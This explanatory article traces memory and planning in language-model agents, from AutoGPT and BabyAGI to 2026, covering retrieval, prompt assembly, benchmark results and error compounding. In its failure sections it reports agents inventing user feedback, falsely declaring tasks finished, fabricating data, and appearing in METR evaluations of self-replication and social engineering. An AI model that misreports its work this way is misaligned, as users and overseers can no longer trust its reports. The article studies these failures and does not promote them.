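# Adding Long-Term Memory and Planning to Language Model Agents, from AutoGPT to 2026

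## What did language models lack that AutoGPT tried to add?

AutoGPT, which appeared in March 2023, is a program that runs OpenAI's language model GPT-4 in a loop. The model proposes a step towards a goal that the user has typed in, and the program carries out the step and returns the result to the model, which proposes another. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. On its own, it keeps no record of what it did earlier and does nothing until someone sends it text. AutoGPT and similar programs tried to make up for both limitations with ordinary code that kept a store of past events and a list of tasks. Developers have been improving these additions, which they call memory and planning, ever since.

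### What happens in one call

A developer uses a language model by sending it text and getting text back, an exchange known as a call. Software first cuts the incoming text into tokens, which can be single characters, pieces of words, whole words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* (2026) estimates that a token is about three quarters of an English word. The network then computes a probability for every token that might come next. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) writes this as $P(w_i \mid w_{<i})$, the probability of the token in position *i* given all the tokens before it. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the computation. Because of this random choice, "I went to the" might continue with "market" one time and "beach" the next,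 and the same question can get different answers.

A network's weights are the numbers inside it that determine these probabilities. OpenAI set GPT-4's weights by training the model to predict the next word in a very large body of documents, then adjusted them using human feedback so that the model would answer a question rather than just continue it. Once a model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed.

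Sumers and colleagues call language models stateless, meaning that nothing carries over from one call to the next. OpenAI's March 2023 announcement, *GPT-4*, lists among the model's limitations that it "does not learn from its experience". A chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation only because the chat software resends the earlier messages with each new one. That was still the normal arrangement in November 2026. According to Anthropic's guide *Using the Messages API*, developers who build on the company's model Claude must send the full history every time. They can include replies that Claude never wrote, and it will continue from the invented conversation because it has no record to check against. A newer option, still in testing, lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation, but a conversation expires five minutes after its last request.

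A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time, including the developer's instructions, the conversation, any web pages pasted in, and the model's own reply. GPT-4's window held 8,192 tokens, or about 6,000 words, and OpenAI gave some customers a version with 32,768, roughly 50 pages. Windows have since grown more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives that model's window as 1,050,000 tokens, and Anthropic's *Models overview* (2026) lists a million for Claude Fable 5.2 and the company's other latest models.

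Agents still need a separate memory even when 750,000 words fit in the window, because each new session starts with an empty window and something has to select what goes in. Filling the window also costs money, because the model processes the whole text again at each call. If every step of a task adds *k* tokens, the model processes *k*(1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens over *n* steps, which grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Twenty steps of 400 tokens come to 84,000 tokens, about $2.50 at GPT-4's launch price, although the final text is only 8,000 tokens long. Caching, which reuses the computation on repeated text, now lowers the bill. Models also make worse use of long texts. Anthropic's *Context windows* (2026) describes "context rot", a fall in accuracy and recall as the number of tokens grows.

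In a limited sense, a model that only answers prompts has no goal of its own. A prompt can contain a goal, and the answer may serve it well, but the computation stops after the last token. No process checks whether the user got what they wanted or starts another attempt. The user has the goal, writes the prompt, judges the answer, and tries again or moves on.

### Agents, scaffolds and retrieval

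Suppose someone wants help planning a five-day trip to Lisbon in May. She needs flights, a hotel and two day trips for at most €1,500, and she will not fly before nine in the morning. On Monday she asks a plain language model and gets a decent itinerary. On Wednesday she opens a new session and asks it to book the hotel they settled on. The model has no record of the hotel and has not checked any prices since Monday. She can look up the prices and paste them in along with Monday's conversation, but then she has to remember the details and supervise the task herself.

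An agent is meant to take over that work. The word stands for a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that the model chooses actions, gets their results back and continues towards a goal. The program around the model is the scaffold: ordinary code that prompts the model, runs its actions and keeps its records. For the trip, one turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The scaffold fills in a template with the goal, the traveller's conditions, recent results and a list of permitted actions, such as searching the web or saving a note.
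2. The model returns text that names an action, say a search for flights to Lisbon on 12 May.
3. The scaffold picks the action out of that text and runs the search.
4. The scaffold adds the results to its records and goes back to step 1.

The model still only takes in text and produces text. It remains stateless inside the loop, and only the scaffold's records last from one turn to the next. In an AutoGPT-style agent, the scaffold also prompts the model to set its own subtasks ("compare flights", "find a hotel near the station") and work through them. The model is a general-purpose one that has not been modified for the job.

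After a few days the records may no longer fit in the window, especially one as small as GPT-4's. The scaffold then has to pick out the few that matter for the step at hand, and a common way is to search by meaning. Another neural network turns each note into an embedding, a list of numbers standing for the text's meaning, so that notes about similar things get similar lists. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the note "no flights before 9 a.m." have the embedding (0.8, 0.2), and the note "hotel breakfast costs €12" have (0.1, 0.9). Before buying tickets, the scaffold embeds the query "which flights suit her?" and gets (0.9, 0.1). It multiplies the lists position by position and adds up the products:

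- flight note: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74
- breakfast note: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

The flight note scores higher, so the scaffold copies it into the prompt. Retrieval means searching a store of past text and copying the best matches into the context window.

Lilian Weng's *LLM-powered Autonomous Agents* (2023), an early survey of such systems, describes this as standard practice, except that large stores use approximate searches, which give up a little accuracy to run much faster. A search can also fail because a relevant note doesn't resemble the query. For example, a search for "book a table by the river" might miss the note "allergic to shellfish". Weng cautions that retrieval gives access to more material but is less powerful than having the text in the context window.

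### Kinds of memory

Sumers and colleagues proposed a vocabulary for what an agent's store can hold. Their framework, CoALA, takes it from cognitive science by way of Soar, an older AI architecture that kept rules, facts and past behaviour apart. CoALA has a working memory, which holds whatever the agent needs for the current step, and three long-term memories:

- Episodic memory holds particular past events. On Tuesday the hotel's website rejected the traveller's card.
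- Semantic memory holds facts about the world and about the agent itself. Trains to Sintra leave from Rossio station.
- Procedural memory holds skills, such as how to fill in the airline's booking form. Some of it sits in the model's weights and some in the scaffold's code, so a designer has to supply part of it before the agent can run at all.

An agent can in principle write to all three kinds of memory. Sumers and colleagues consider procedural memory by far the riskiest to change, because new code can introduce bugs or let the agent get around its designers' intentions.

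*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) describes CoALA as the standard reference on the subject, but finds that the framework distinguishes facts from events without giving separate rules for keeping them up to date. A fact should stand until newer evidence replaces it, while an event should fade unless it proves to be part of a pattern. If the hotel raises its price on Thursday, the agent should overwrite Monday's price, but the rejected card stops mattering once the booking has gone through. The criticism seems fair, and Sumers and colleagues partly acknowledged the problem in 2023, when they wrote that research on language agents had paid little attention to modifying and deleting memories.

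### The comparison with human thinking

In April 2023, within weeks of AutoGPT's release, Seth Herd compared such programs with the human mind. Herd, who had studied how the brain controls its own thinking for some twenty years, thought a language model alone resembled a person with a superb automatic command of language but no goal-directed control, no memory of past events and no senses. Its context window was a rough analogue of working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about at the moment. AutoGPT filled some of the gaps by adding saved text, which served as episodic memory, and an outer script. The script split the user's goal into subgoals and called the model again to judge whether each attempt had succeeded. This was a simple form of executive function, the brain's control of its own processing.

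The parallel with the brain is closest for episodic memory. When a person's situation partly matches a past one, the hippocampus fills in the rest of the episode and brings it back into working memory. AutoGPT similarly pasted loosely matching text back into the context window. Herd also expected the agent's parts to strengthen each other. For example, if an agent failed to order a hairbrush online, another call to the model could identify the difficult part of the task, and the scaffold could use that answer to look up earlier orders from similar websites. Good recall would in turn keep irrelevant text out of the window. Herd based this argument on how brains work, and acknowledged at the time that the programs' abilities were largely untested.

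Two years later, Herd's *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) compared language models without long-term memory to a knowledgeable worker with dense anterograde amnesia, a rare condition in which brain damage prevents a person from forming new memories. Such a worker could do simple office tasks from written instructions, but even data entry has common errors and odd cases. An ordinary employee learns to spot them, perhaps after one hint that two fields tend to get swapped. For the worker with amnesia, somebody has to write each one into the instructions, and Herd reports that people who build agents find this maddening. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made much the same comparison in a 2025 post that the newsletter Latent Space reproduced. He described a coworker with anterograde amnesia whose only short-term memory is the context window.

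Both comparisons are loose. Human working memory holds only about seven items for 20 to 30 seconds, by Weng's figures, and people actively select, maintain and rework what is in it. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, describes the standard context window as mainly a passive, read-only buffer. CoALA avoids this problem by placing working memory in the scaffold, as a record that lasts across calls and that the scaffold uses to assemble each prompt. *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (2025) objects instead that treating window size as working memory confuses the length of a text with how much a model must handle at once. Planning a trip around six conditions that all affect one another may be much harder than finding a museum's hours in a 200-page guidebook, even though the prompt is only a few lines long.

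Language models may also lack a way to hold something in mind without writing it down. A person can think of a number and keep it to themselves. A model can reply that it has thought of a number, and then that the number is not 4, but no chosen number appears in the text passed to the next call. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) examines how to tell whether there was a number at all. It also criticises tests of working memory in models. People taking these tests see the items one at a time and have to remember them, but researchers have put all the items into the model's context, where it can look up the answer.

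According to Herd, executive function in the brain consists largely of small learned decisions about what to think about next. AutoGPT instead had a script that programmers had written in advance, and the script used the language model's own judgement to check the model's work.

The amnesia comparison assumes an otherwise competent worker, which was doubtful when Herd made it. Judging by agent projects in 2025, Herd thought that general incompetence held agents back more than missing memory did, and that agents could not yet direct a memory system well. A model's amnesia is also not permanent. Developers can train the weights further on new material, which *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* likens to the way people acquire facts and skills, though this takes time and computing and has sometimes damaged abilities the model already had.

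### When a function counts as mature

A memory or planning function is mature when it measurably improves an agent's work and people can rely on it without watching it. The Lisbon trip can illustrate three tests of progress toward that point.

- The function works in a demonstration. Someone shows a run in which the agent retrieves the note about early flights on Thursday and picks a later one. This proves that it can happen, but the presenter may have thrown away nine other runs.
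- It beats the same agent without it in a controlled comparison. Researchers give one model the same hundred trips to organise, with the store of notes switched on and then off, and count the plans that meet every condition. The model has to be the same in both, because an agent from 2026 with a memory would beat one from 2023 without, even if the memory did nothing.
- People rely on it unattended. The traveller lets the agent buy the tickets and reads the confirmation afterwards.

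An agent can do well in the comparison and still be far from earning that last kind of trust. An agent that gets each step right with probability 0.98 and never catches its own mistakes completes 20 steps without an error about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). A memory that raised this figure from 50% to 67% would be a large improvement, but few people would trust the agent with a credit card. In mid-2023, AutoGPT had got only as far as the demonstration. Weng called it a cool proof of concept with many reliability problems.

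## How did AutoGPT and BabyAGI remember and plan?

Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the video game company Significant Gravitas, released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023. Two days earlier, the venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima had shared a similar program on Twitter as the Task-Driven Autonomous Agent. Nakajima then cut it to 140 lines, 105 of them code, and published it as BabyAGI (on 3 April, according to noze's *BabyAGI*). The name came from people's reactions to the first version, and Nakajima noted that it did not mean the program was artificial general intelligence (AGI).

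Both programs stored past results as embeddings and pasted the closest matches back into the prompt. To plan, AutoGPT had the model write a new plan in every reply, while BabyAGI kept a task list in the scaffold.

### One cycle of AutoGPT

A user starts by giving the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. Corin (2023), in *Auto-GPT*, named one agent Chef-GPT, gave it the role of an AI that helps find what to cook tonight, and set two goals, to find a simple and healthy recipe and to write it to a file. AutoGPT saves this information and puts it near the top of every prompt.

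The rest of the instructions, which Weng reprints in full, are the same for every user. They tell the model not to ask the user for help, and to save anything important to a file immediately because its short-term memory holds only about 4,000 words. They then list 20 commands, including ones to search Google, look for the answer to a question on a web page, read and write files, run a Python program, start a helper agent, send a tweet, do nothing, and announce that the model has finished.

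An early version of AutoGPT's code shows how the program assembles the prompt for each step:

1. It joins the last nine messages into one piece of text and searches the memory for the ten entries closest to it.
2. It starts the prompt with the fixed instructions and goals, the date and time, and the memories it has found, under the words "This reminds you of these events from your past".
3. If all this exceeds 2,500 tokens, it drops memories one at a time until the rest fits.
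4. It works backwards through the message history, adding the newest messages first, and stops when the next one would not fit. It always keeps 1,000 tokens free for the reply.
5. It adds the latest user message and sends everything to the model.

With a window of 4,000 tokens, the program could send 3,000, and instructions and memories might take up 2,500 of those. That would leave 500 tokens, or about 375 words, for everything the agent had just done. GPT-4's window of 8,192 tokens would leave about 4,700.

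The model has to reply in JSON, a text format with labelled fields that ordinary code can read. Corin also asked AutoGPT to manage an investment portfolio, and the table paraphrases the model's first reply.

| Field | What the prompt asks for | Reply in Corin's run |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts | A thought | Find out how the financial market is doing before allocating the portfolio, starting with a Google search |
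| Reasoning | The reasoning behind it | Good decisions need current information, and a search is a quick way to get it |
| Plan | A short bulleted list giving the long-term plan | Search for information on the market, then analyse it and decide on the allocation |
| Criticism | Constructive self-criticism | Make sure the information is reliable and recent, and don't depend on one source |
| Command | One command with its arguments | Google "current state of the financial market" |

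sudoapps's *technical dive into autogpt* explains that the program looks up the command's name and runs the matching function. By default, it waits for the user's approval before running the function, though a user can approve several commands in advance or let the agent run continuously. After the function runs, the program adds the result to the message history and starts the next cycle.

Only the command in the reply has any direct effect. AutoGPT shows the plan to the user, but no code ticks off its items or checks that the command follows from it. The plan reaches the next step only because the whole reply goes into the message history, where the model can read it when it writes the next plan. In a second attempt at the portfolio, Corin's agent wrote a five-item plan that began with analysing the current portfolio, then chose the "do nothing" command. Corin asked for some stocks worth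 buying. The agent replied with the same five items and chose "do nothing" again.

The extra fields could still help because the plan and the criticism come before the command and can influence which one the model picks. Asking for the command first would lose that benefit.

### What a run cost

In its early versions AutoGPT used a cheaper model, GPT-3.5, for the main loop unless the user changed the settings, according to a book on the program from Packt. The notes for AutoGPT's *Auto-GPT v0.4.4* say that this version chose its commands with GPT-4. At GPT-4's 2023 prices, a step with 7,000 tokens in and 500 out cost:

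- input: 7,000 × $0.03 / 1,000 = $0.21
- output: 500 × $0.06 / 1,000 = $0.03

That comes to $0.24 a step, or $12 for 50 steps. Seven eighths of the cost is for input, much of which repeats the input from the previous step.

The cost per step stops rising once the window is full, because the program then leaves out old messages. The $12 covers only the main loop. AutoGPT made further calls to read web pages and run helper agents, and from version 0.3.0 it also made a call after every interaction to update a summary of the work so far.

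### What AutoGPT's memory held

Leaving out old messages keeps the cost down, but the agent then needs another way to retrieve their contents, which the vector memory provided. According to Zilliz's *Revolutionizing Autonomous AI*, AutoGPT turned the command and its result into an embedding after each step and stored it. Zilliz sells a hosted version of Milvus, one of the databases AutoGPT could use to store these embeddings.

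A vector database is software for searching large numbers of embeddings quickly. AutoGPT supported three of them (Pinecone, Milvus and Weaviate) as well as Redis, a general-purpose data store, but required none. Without one, the program kept its memories in a JSON file on the user's computer, with each piece of text followed by its embedding, as Zilliz's *Auto GPT Explained* shows.

A test in AutoGPT's code contains a small example of recall. The prompt is "What is your favorite color?" and the memory is "You once painted your room blue." The program only has to include the memory in the model's input, and the model makes any connection between the memory and the question.

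Because the search retrieves ten memories, it returns everything in the store until there are more than ten entries. At the last step of a 50-step run, it picks 10 entries out of 49. But the store also includes the steps the agent has just taken, and these will often be the closest match to a query made from the last nine messages. Suppose the agent planning the Lisbon trip learned at step 3 that the traveller won't fly before nine in the morning. To be retrieved at step 40, that entry has to rank above several recent ones about hotel prices, which may already be in the prompt as part of the message history.

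The model had some influence over the search, because its own thoughts were among the nine messages that formed the next query. If it wrote about flights, it was more likely to get memories about flights one step later. Thinking about similar events therefore did help it remember, as one line of its instructions stated.

Users could also load documents, such as a software manual, into the memory before a run. The *Memory* page of AutoGPT's documentation describes a separate script that cut the files into overlapping pieces and stored each piece as its own entry. The overlap kept some of the surrounding text with each piece, but it also created more entries to store and embed. According to the same page, this feature had stopped working by version 0.4.7.

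It also mentions that AutoGPT erased its memory every time it started, unless the user had chosen Redis and changed a setting. For most users, then, the vector memory kept information that no longer fit in the context window, but only within a single session. If the traveller in the Lisbon example closed the program on Monday, the agent would start with an empty store on Wednesday. The files the agent had written would still be on her disk, which made them better long-term memory in this respect, though it would have to open them to use them.

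### Why AutoGPT dropped vector databases

The developers soon started to rebuild the memory. AutoGPT's *Releases* notes for version 0.3.0 attribute most remaining problems to the memory system and the way the program generated prompts. That version added the running summary, which did not depend on finding the right entry by similarity.

According to RogerWoods, in *AutoGPT gives up vector databases, Do we still need them?*, the maintainer Reinier van der Leer asked other developers in May 2023 whether supporting several kinds of memory store was worth it. He was considering dropping all of them except the local file, then writing a new version for Redis. Version 0.4.0 removed Pinecone, Milvus and Weaviate, which no longer worked with the revised memory code, and Redis, which the developers expected to bring back soon. The company Weaviate published a notice about the change, dated 5 June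 2023, that directed users to version 0.3.1.

The developers said they removed the databases so that they could work faster, with only the local file to support. They called the removal a stop-gap. RogerWoods suggests that the databases probably weren't worth running and maintaining, which is plausible but an outsider's guess. The release notes don't report any test comparing the agent with and without a database.

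AutoGPT still stored embeddings in the local file at this point, and its developers described the new code as a foundation for better retrieval. Vector databases are useful when there are millions of entries, so one would have added little in runs of this length. OpenAI's embeddings had 1,536 numbers each, so comparing a query with 50 memories takes 50 × 1,536 = 76,800 multiplications, which an ordinary laptop does in far less than a second.

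The replacement for Redis does not seem to have arrived. The documentation from around version 0.4.7 lists Redis among the stores the project had removed. Later, during a code clean-up, a contributor deleted AutoGPT's whole memory folder and its settings as unused, along with parts of what the contributor called a "failed re-arch". By then the agent was working without the vector memory.

### BabyAGI's task list

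BabyAGI's user supplies an objective and a first task. The program then repeats a loop with three calls to the model, which LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* names execution, task creation and task prioritization. LangChain is a library for building programs around language models, and its developers wrote their own version of BabyAGI. In outline, the loop is:

```
tasks = [first_task]

while tasks is not empty:
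    task     = remove the first item from tasks
    memories = find related results in the store

    result   = MODEL("Do this task", objective, task, memories)
    save result and its embedding in the store

    new      = MODEL("Create new tasks", objective, task, result, tasks)
    add new to the end of tasks

    tasks    = MODEL("Put these in order", objective, tasks)
```

People often described the three calls as three agents. They are three prompts, and the same model can answer all of them.

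For the Lisbon trip, the first task might be "list what the traveller has to decide". The first call lists flights, a hotel and two day trips. The second turns these into three new tasks, and the third puts the flight task first because the hotel dates depend on it. On the next pass, the program takes "compare flights" off the list and repeats the three calls.

BabyAGI's memory worked much like AutoGPT's. It stored each result in Pinecone and retrieved related results as context for later tasks. LangChain's version keeps the embeddings in RAM and ranks them by straight-line distance from the query, smallest first, whereas ranking by dot product puts the largest first. If every embedding has length 1, the two methods give the same order, because $\|a-b\|^2 = 2 - 2\,a \cdot b$.

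A task could stay on BabyAGI's list after the result that prompted it had left the context window, whereas a step in AutoGPT could disappear if the model left it out of its next plan. BabyAGI needed three model calls per task instead of one, however, and it could still lose tasks. When reordering the list, the model rewrote it and could drop an item by mistake.

BabyAGI also had far less access to outside information than AutoGPT, which could run web searches. The original script used only OpenAI's models and Pinecone, so it "executed" a task by having the model write an answer. Given the task "compare flights", it could produce a plausible comparison without looking up any fares. The program would then save this text as a result, and later tasks would build on it.

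BabyAGI's README describes the loop as infinite, while sudoapps says that it stops when no tasks remain. Whether the list empties depends on how many tasks the second call adds. Each pass removes one task and adds an average of *m* new ones, so a list that starts with one task has about 1 + *n*(*m* − 1) after *n* passes. With three new tasks per pass, 41 are waiting after 20 passes. The list can only run out if the model creates fewer than one new task per pass on average, and the program had no other test of whether it had met the objective. Nakajima warned users that running the script continuously could lead to heavy use of OpenAI's paid service.

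## What did the first agents achieve, and why did they fail?

People who tried AutoGPT and BabyAGI in April 2023 got some usable research and summaries, but many runs got stuck repeating the same steps, drifted from the goal or stopped before finishing. Later that year, researchers tested similar agents on fixed sets of tasks, and the agents failed most of them.

### Tests by users and journalists

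Kahn's *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (2023) lists what people said they were doing with the programs by mid-April. Some posted videos of BabyAGI looking for sales prospects. Others used AutoGPT to research products or prepare podcasts, and several used versions of it to write, test and debug software. Users chose which runs to post, so these reports don't show how often the agents failed.

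Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, looked for actual accomplishments that month and found almost none. Mowshowitz first answered "nothing", then immediately added that some people found AutoGPT quicker for market research than GPT-4 or Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Most of the favourable reports described things those chatbots could already do, perhaps with a little more prompting. Mowshowitz acknowledged that people with a useful tool don't always post about it, but the lack of reported accomplishments was still surprising given how excited everyone was.

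Journalists who ran the programs described the failures in more detail. Avram Piltch of Tom's Hardware asked AutoGPT for a three-page website for an invented web design company. It took 45 minutes and dozens of steps to write the three pages. Piltch had told it that the company collects no user data, but it wrote in the privacy policy that the company might collect names, addresses and browsing behaviour. In another session, AutoGPT wrote a Windows tutorial and proposed testing it on a group of users. About ten seconds later it reported that it had refined the text based on their feedback, although there were no users.

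The reporter in New Atlas' *The insane promise* had the most success with an agent for finding campfire songs. It picked five and saved their lyrics and chords, though it swapped one song for another without mentioning it. It then looked for more songs, browsing music websites aimlessly for at least ten steps until the reporter stopped it. By then the run had used 94 requests and cost 45 cents. An agent meant to find technology stories got stuck in a loop of Google searches almost immediately. Another, set up as a social media manager, had produced one bland strategy document after 20 steps and was also looping.

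Some runs did finish. In Cosmos' *Tooling up with Auto-GPT*, the program gathered science news, summarised it and stopped. The reporter could have done the same work with ChatGPT's help, but AutoGPT worked out the steps itself. The task was short and had an obvious end, which probably helped.

### Controlled tests

GAIA is a set of 466 questions that are simple for people but take several steps to answer. One asks how many patients enrolled in a particular acne trial, according to a US government website. Each question has one short correct answer, so a program can mark the responses. Level 1 questions generally take up to five steps and at most one tool, such as a web browser. Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and several tools, and Level 3 questions can take any number of steps and tools. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) had a co-author who worked at AutoGPT.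 The paper compared AutoGPT with GPT-4 alone, GPT-4 using plugins (add-on tools that a person picked for each question), and people.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Minutes per Level 1 question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 0.2 |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.6 |
| GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 0.7 |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 6.8 |

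These percentages mean that AutoGPT correctly answered 22 of the 466 questions, 21 of them at Level 1, while GPT-4 alone averaged about 20. AutoGPT did better than GPT-4 alone at Level 1 in Mialon and colleagues' own figures, though they call its results disappointing even there. It did worse at Level 2, where a plan should have been more useful.

Plain GPT-4 couldn't open a web page, so AutoGPT should have had a large advantage. The plugins more than tripled GPT-4's score at Level 1, which suggests that tools helped a lot when a person chose them and that AutoGPT got little of that benefit. Agents have since improved a lot on these questions, and the best one in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) answered about 65% of the 165 in GAIA's public set.

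In *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, Yang, Yue and He (2023) adapted AutoGPT to two simulated environments. WebShop is a shopping site with 1.18 million products from Amazon. The agent might have to buy a faux-leather folding storage box of a given size, and it succeeds only if the product, options and price all match the request. ALFWorld is a text game about household chores, such as heating a mug and putting it on the countertop. The researchers compared AutoGPT with smaller models trained to imitate demonstrations of these tasks.

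With GPT-4, AutoGPT got 24% of 50 purchases right. The imitation model got 22.7%, a difference of less than one purchase. In ALFWorld, AutoGPT won 48.5% of 134 games, compared with 30.6% for the imitation model, even though AutoGPT had fewer steps per game (35 instead of 50). Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in the same scaffold made a much larger difference, raising the number of ALFWorld wins from 10 to 65.

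Yang and colleagues concluded that AutoGPT had potential for practical use, which seems generous given that it got one purchase in four right. They didn't run GPT-4 in a simpler loop without AutoGPT's memory and written plans, so their results don't show whether those features helped.

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, investigated whether agents could acquire resources and copy themselves without human help (*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, 2023). They built four agents from two versions of GPT-4 and one of Claude, with scaffolds that let the model write down its reasoning and run commands. Three of the agents could also browse the web and hand subtasks to new copies of themselves. Each agent tried 12 tasks, from finding a password on a computer to retraining a language model on rented machines.

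The agents completed 9 of the 48 runs, all on four of the easier tasks: finding the password, making a phone call through an online service, listing the most-read BBC articles and looking up an election result on Wikipedia. They completed none of the 32 runs on the other eight tasks, although they often wrote plausible plans and got many individual steps right.

### Why the runs failed

Many people blamed memory. Sully Omar, a developer quoted in Fast Company Middle East's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI*, said agents went in loops because they couldn't tell what they had already done. Piltch saw something similar in BabyAGI, which wrote a list of five tutorials, completed the first and then replaced the whole list, sometimes with a topic it had just covered. Both explanations are guesses from watching the programs, since neither Omar nor Piltch reports testing whether a better record of past actions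 stopped the loops.

Kinniment and colleagues' evidence suggests that forgetting was only part of the problem. In their summary of the 39 runs that fell short, they mention loops or repeated failing commands in 11. But the scaffold put the agent's past thoughts, actions and results into every prompt, dropping the oldest only when the context window was full, so an agent could repeat a failed command while the record of the failure was still in its prompt. In Corin's portfolio run, too, AutoGPT chose "do nothing" twice in a row with its first attempt still in the message history.

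Kinniment and colleagues set the models to always pick the most probable token, to make runs easier to reproduce, and this may have made loops worse. If a failed command barely changes the prompt, the most probable reply may well be the same command again. They thought small changes to this setting, the scaffold or the model's training might affect looping.

Other failures were more clearly caused by lost information. One agent lost track of its login details while looking for a company's new employees, and another didn't save the key it needed to get into a rented computer. Agents that delegated subtasks to copies of themselves often left out passwords, even though the copies could see only the messages they were sent. A better memory store would help with these failures only if the agent also saved the right information in it.

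None of these tests shows how often agents retrieved the wrong memory. The METR agents had no store of embeddings to search, and the scores for AutoGPT don't record which memories it retrieved. AutoGPT's developers blamed the memory system for many of its problems but published no measurements.

Irrelevant memories could plausibly mislead a weak model, though the closest evidence concerns suggested actions rather than memories. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues added such suggestions to AutoGPT's prompt. Random suggestions cut GPT-3.5's success in WebShop from 12% to 6%. In ALFWorld, where the suggestions came from the imitation model and were often repetitive, GPT-3.5's wins fell from 10 to 4. GPT-4 rejected most of the suggestions and did slightly better than it had without them.

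Subtasks that didn't serve the goal are easier to document. Omar's agent was supposed to research the market for waterproof shoes but got sidetracked into researching shoelaces. A METR agent that had to count the dogs in a picture set out to train its own image recognition system, then made up the data for it. In another test, an agent had to trick a consenting student into revealing a university password. It assigned a copy of itself to research the student but didn't mention the university. The copy researched someone else with the same name, and the agent based its email on that person's interests.

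Kinniment and colleagues found that one of their GPT-4 agents often divided a task sensibly at the start, but its plans were vague about the difficult parts and it rarely revised them when things went badly. In a retrospective, *"Goldilocks" Agents and the Power of Custom Cognitive Architectures*, the investor Sequoia Capital argues that AutoGPT's design was too general and unconstrained to work reliably. This would explain why a narrow job like summarising science news went well, though Sequoia Capital didn't test the idea.

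The failure with the best numerical evidence is agents misjudging their own work. When Yang and colleagues ran AutoGPT with Claude, it completed 79% of the ALFWorld games but got only 8% right. "Completed" seems to mean that the agent announced it had finished. If so, it was wrong in about 95 of the 106 games it said it had finished. With GPT-4 in WebShop, AutoGPT bought something in 34 of 50 attempts, and 22 of those purchases were wrong. Piltch's privacy policy and imaginary user feedback are failures of the same kind. The campfire agent made the opposite mistake and kept working after it had finished.

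Agents also misdiagnosed their errors. Some of the METR agents attributed failures to invalid login details when the real cause was a bug in their code or missing software. Perfect memory would not fix this problem, because the agent would remember the wrong explanation.

Browsing failed often, but it's hard to say whether the tools or the models were at fault. Four of the 11 METR runs with loops or repeated commands got stuck while browsing, and Kinniment and colleagues were confident that a much better browsing tool was possible. In one run, a person had to scroll the page for the agent because of a bug. The GPT-4 agents' tool showed only the current page and the commands so far, while Claude's kept earlier pages in view, which let the agent notice when scrolling had changed nothing. Some browsing loops may therefore have been memory failures, though nobody ran the same model with both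 versions to check.

*AutoGen* (2023), which introduced a competing framework, reports trouble even getting AutoGPT to follow the instructions for MiniWob++, a benchmark of small web tasks. The GAIA scores also suggest that tools mattered, since GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins scored twice as high as AutoGPT at Level 1. But the person picking the plugins was making decisions that AutoGPT had to make for itself.

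### How errors compound

An agent that gets most steps right can still fail most long tasks. Suppose a task has $n$ steps, the agent gets each one right with probability $p$ regardless of what happened before, and a single mistake ruins the result. It then completes the task with probability $p^n$. At 95% per step, the probability of completing a 20-step task is $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$.

For an agent to have an even chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake, its per-step reliability $p$ must satisfy $p^{100} = 0.5$. This gives $p = 0.5^{1/100} \approx 0.993$, or about seven mistakes per thousand steps.

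| Reliability per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 98% | 67% | 13% | 34 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.3% | 87% | 50% | 99 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 |

The last column comes from solving $p^n = 0.5$, which gives $n = \ln 0.5 / \ln p$, or roughly $0.69/(1-p)$ when $p$ is close to 1. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles the length of task an agent has an even chance of completing, so a model that seems only slightly better at single steps can be far more useful in a loop.

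The formula also predicts that doubling the number of steps squares the chance of success, and the GAIA scores allow a rough check. If Level 2 questions take about twice as many steps as Level 1 questions, GPT-4 with plugins should have fallen from 30.3% to 9.2%, and it scored 9.7%. AutoGPT should have scored 2.1% but scored 0.4%, and people should have scored 88% but scored 92%. Level 2 questions also need more tools, so length can't be the only difference, and the close match for GPT-4 with plugins may be luck.

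People probably do better than the formula predicts partly because they notice and fix mistakes. Agents could sometimes do this in 2023. When a METR agent's command failed because the computer had no program called "python", it tried "python3" and the phone call went through. In another run, the same agent corrected the permissions on a key file after getting an error message that they were too open.

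Agents can complete many more tasks if they repair their mistakes. If an agent fixes a fraction $r$ of its mistakes before they do any harm, the chance of a harmful mistake at each step falls from $1-p$ to $(1-p)(1-r)$. An agent that gets 95% of steps right and repairs four in five of its mistakes has a 1% chance of a harmful mistake per step. It then completes 82% of 20-step tasks instead of 36%, provided the repairs don't use up too many extra steps.

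Errors are also correlated, because some tasks are much harder for an agent than others. If an agent gets 99% of steps right in nine tasks out of ten and only 59% in the tenth, its average is still 95%, but it completes about 74% of 20-step tasks, twice what the simple formula predicts. It fails nearly every task in the hard tenth, and rerunning them would rarely help. The METR results somewhat resemble this pattern, since all four agents found the password and none completed any of the eight hardest tasks.

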